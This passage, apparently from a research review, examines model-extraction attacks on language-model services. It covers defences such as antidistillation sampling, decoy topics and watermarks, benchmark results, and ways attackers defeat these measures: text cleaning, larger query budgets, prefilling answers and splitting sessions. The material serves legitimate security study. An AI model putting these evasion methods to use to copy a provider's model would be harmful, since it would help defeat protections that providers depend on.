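If extraction looks like ordinary use, a provider can try to make its model's text less useful for training. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of the model's reasoning, which has this effect but also makes it harder for an honest customer to check how the model reached its answer. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code revealed two more such measures. One summarises the model's reasoning between tool uses, and the other adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions.

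The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests three published defenses. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) makes the target choose words that should harm a substitute's training. DOGe retrains the target so that its answers make poor training data, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. The target was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the substitutes had 7 billion. The third attack, SODA, trains the substitute to prefer the target's answers to its own. The table gives the substitutes' average accuracy on six tasks after 1,000 queries.

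| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only one of the nine combinations reduced accuracy by more than about a point, and two made the substitute slightly better. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The attack also used only a thousand queries, far fewer than the campaigns of 2026, so the effect of these defences at that scale is unknown.

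ADS had looked much stronger in its original evaluation, where it reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the target's by 20%. In June 2026, Libon and colleagues argued that such a result depends as much on the assumed attacker as on the defence. They asked researchers to specify how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the service lets customers control and see.

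In the original test, the attacker sent one query for each of 5,231 mathematics problems and did not process the answers. Libon and colleagues kept the same models and problems but assumed a slightly more capable attacker. Simple cleaning of the collected text, which needs no extra queries, recovered much of the lost accuracy. With twice as many queries, the three weakest settings of ADS had almost no effect. On a service that lets customers write the start of the model's answer, an attacker who could send enough queries removed nearly all of the protection at every setting that left the target reasonably useful.

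Their fairest test gives the attacker as many attempts per problem as an honest customer needs to get a correct answer. If the target answers correctly 70% of the time under a defence, and each attempt is independent, that is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 attempts. An attacker with 5,231 problems therefore gets about 7,500 queries. A stronger defence makes the target wrong more often, so honest customers need more attempts and the attacker's allowance grows to match. With budgets calculated from the target's actual success rate, the students recovered almost all of their accuracy at the stronger settings.

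*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a system designed to waste the attacker's queries. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a mention of a factual but useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to the answer. An attacker whose program picks its next question from the previous answer follows the mention into a network of 1,500 such topics. In tests with GPT-4.1 on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the substitute models' agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, and legitimate users' accuracy did not fall. Attackers who choose their questions in advance have little reason to follow these mentions, and splitting the queries between sessions delays the trap. The system also treats requests for explanations as a sign of extraction, although students often make such requests.

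### Proving a theft afterwards

Some defences are meant to prove copying rather than prevent it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the target's text that a substitute should learn in training. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds, and none left a reliable trace across the three attacks. One of them, Radioactivity, gave seemingly overwhelming evidence of the watermark in the QEDKS substitute, with a *p*-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. But it gave practically the same value for a substitute trained on answers without the watermark, so the test must have responded to something other than the watermark.

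The benchmark also includes DuFFin, which compares a suspect model's answers with the target's on 508 questions. DuFFin scored the SeqKD and SODA substitutes lower than all four models that had not learned from the target's answers, so a company relying on those scores would have accused the wrong developers.
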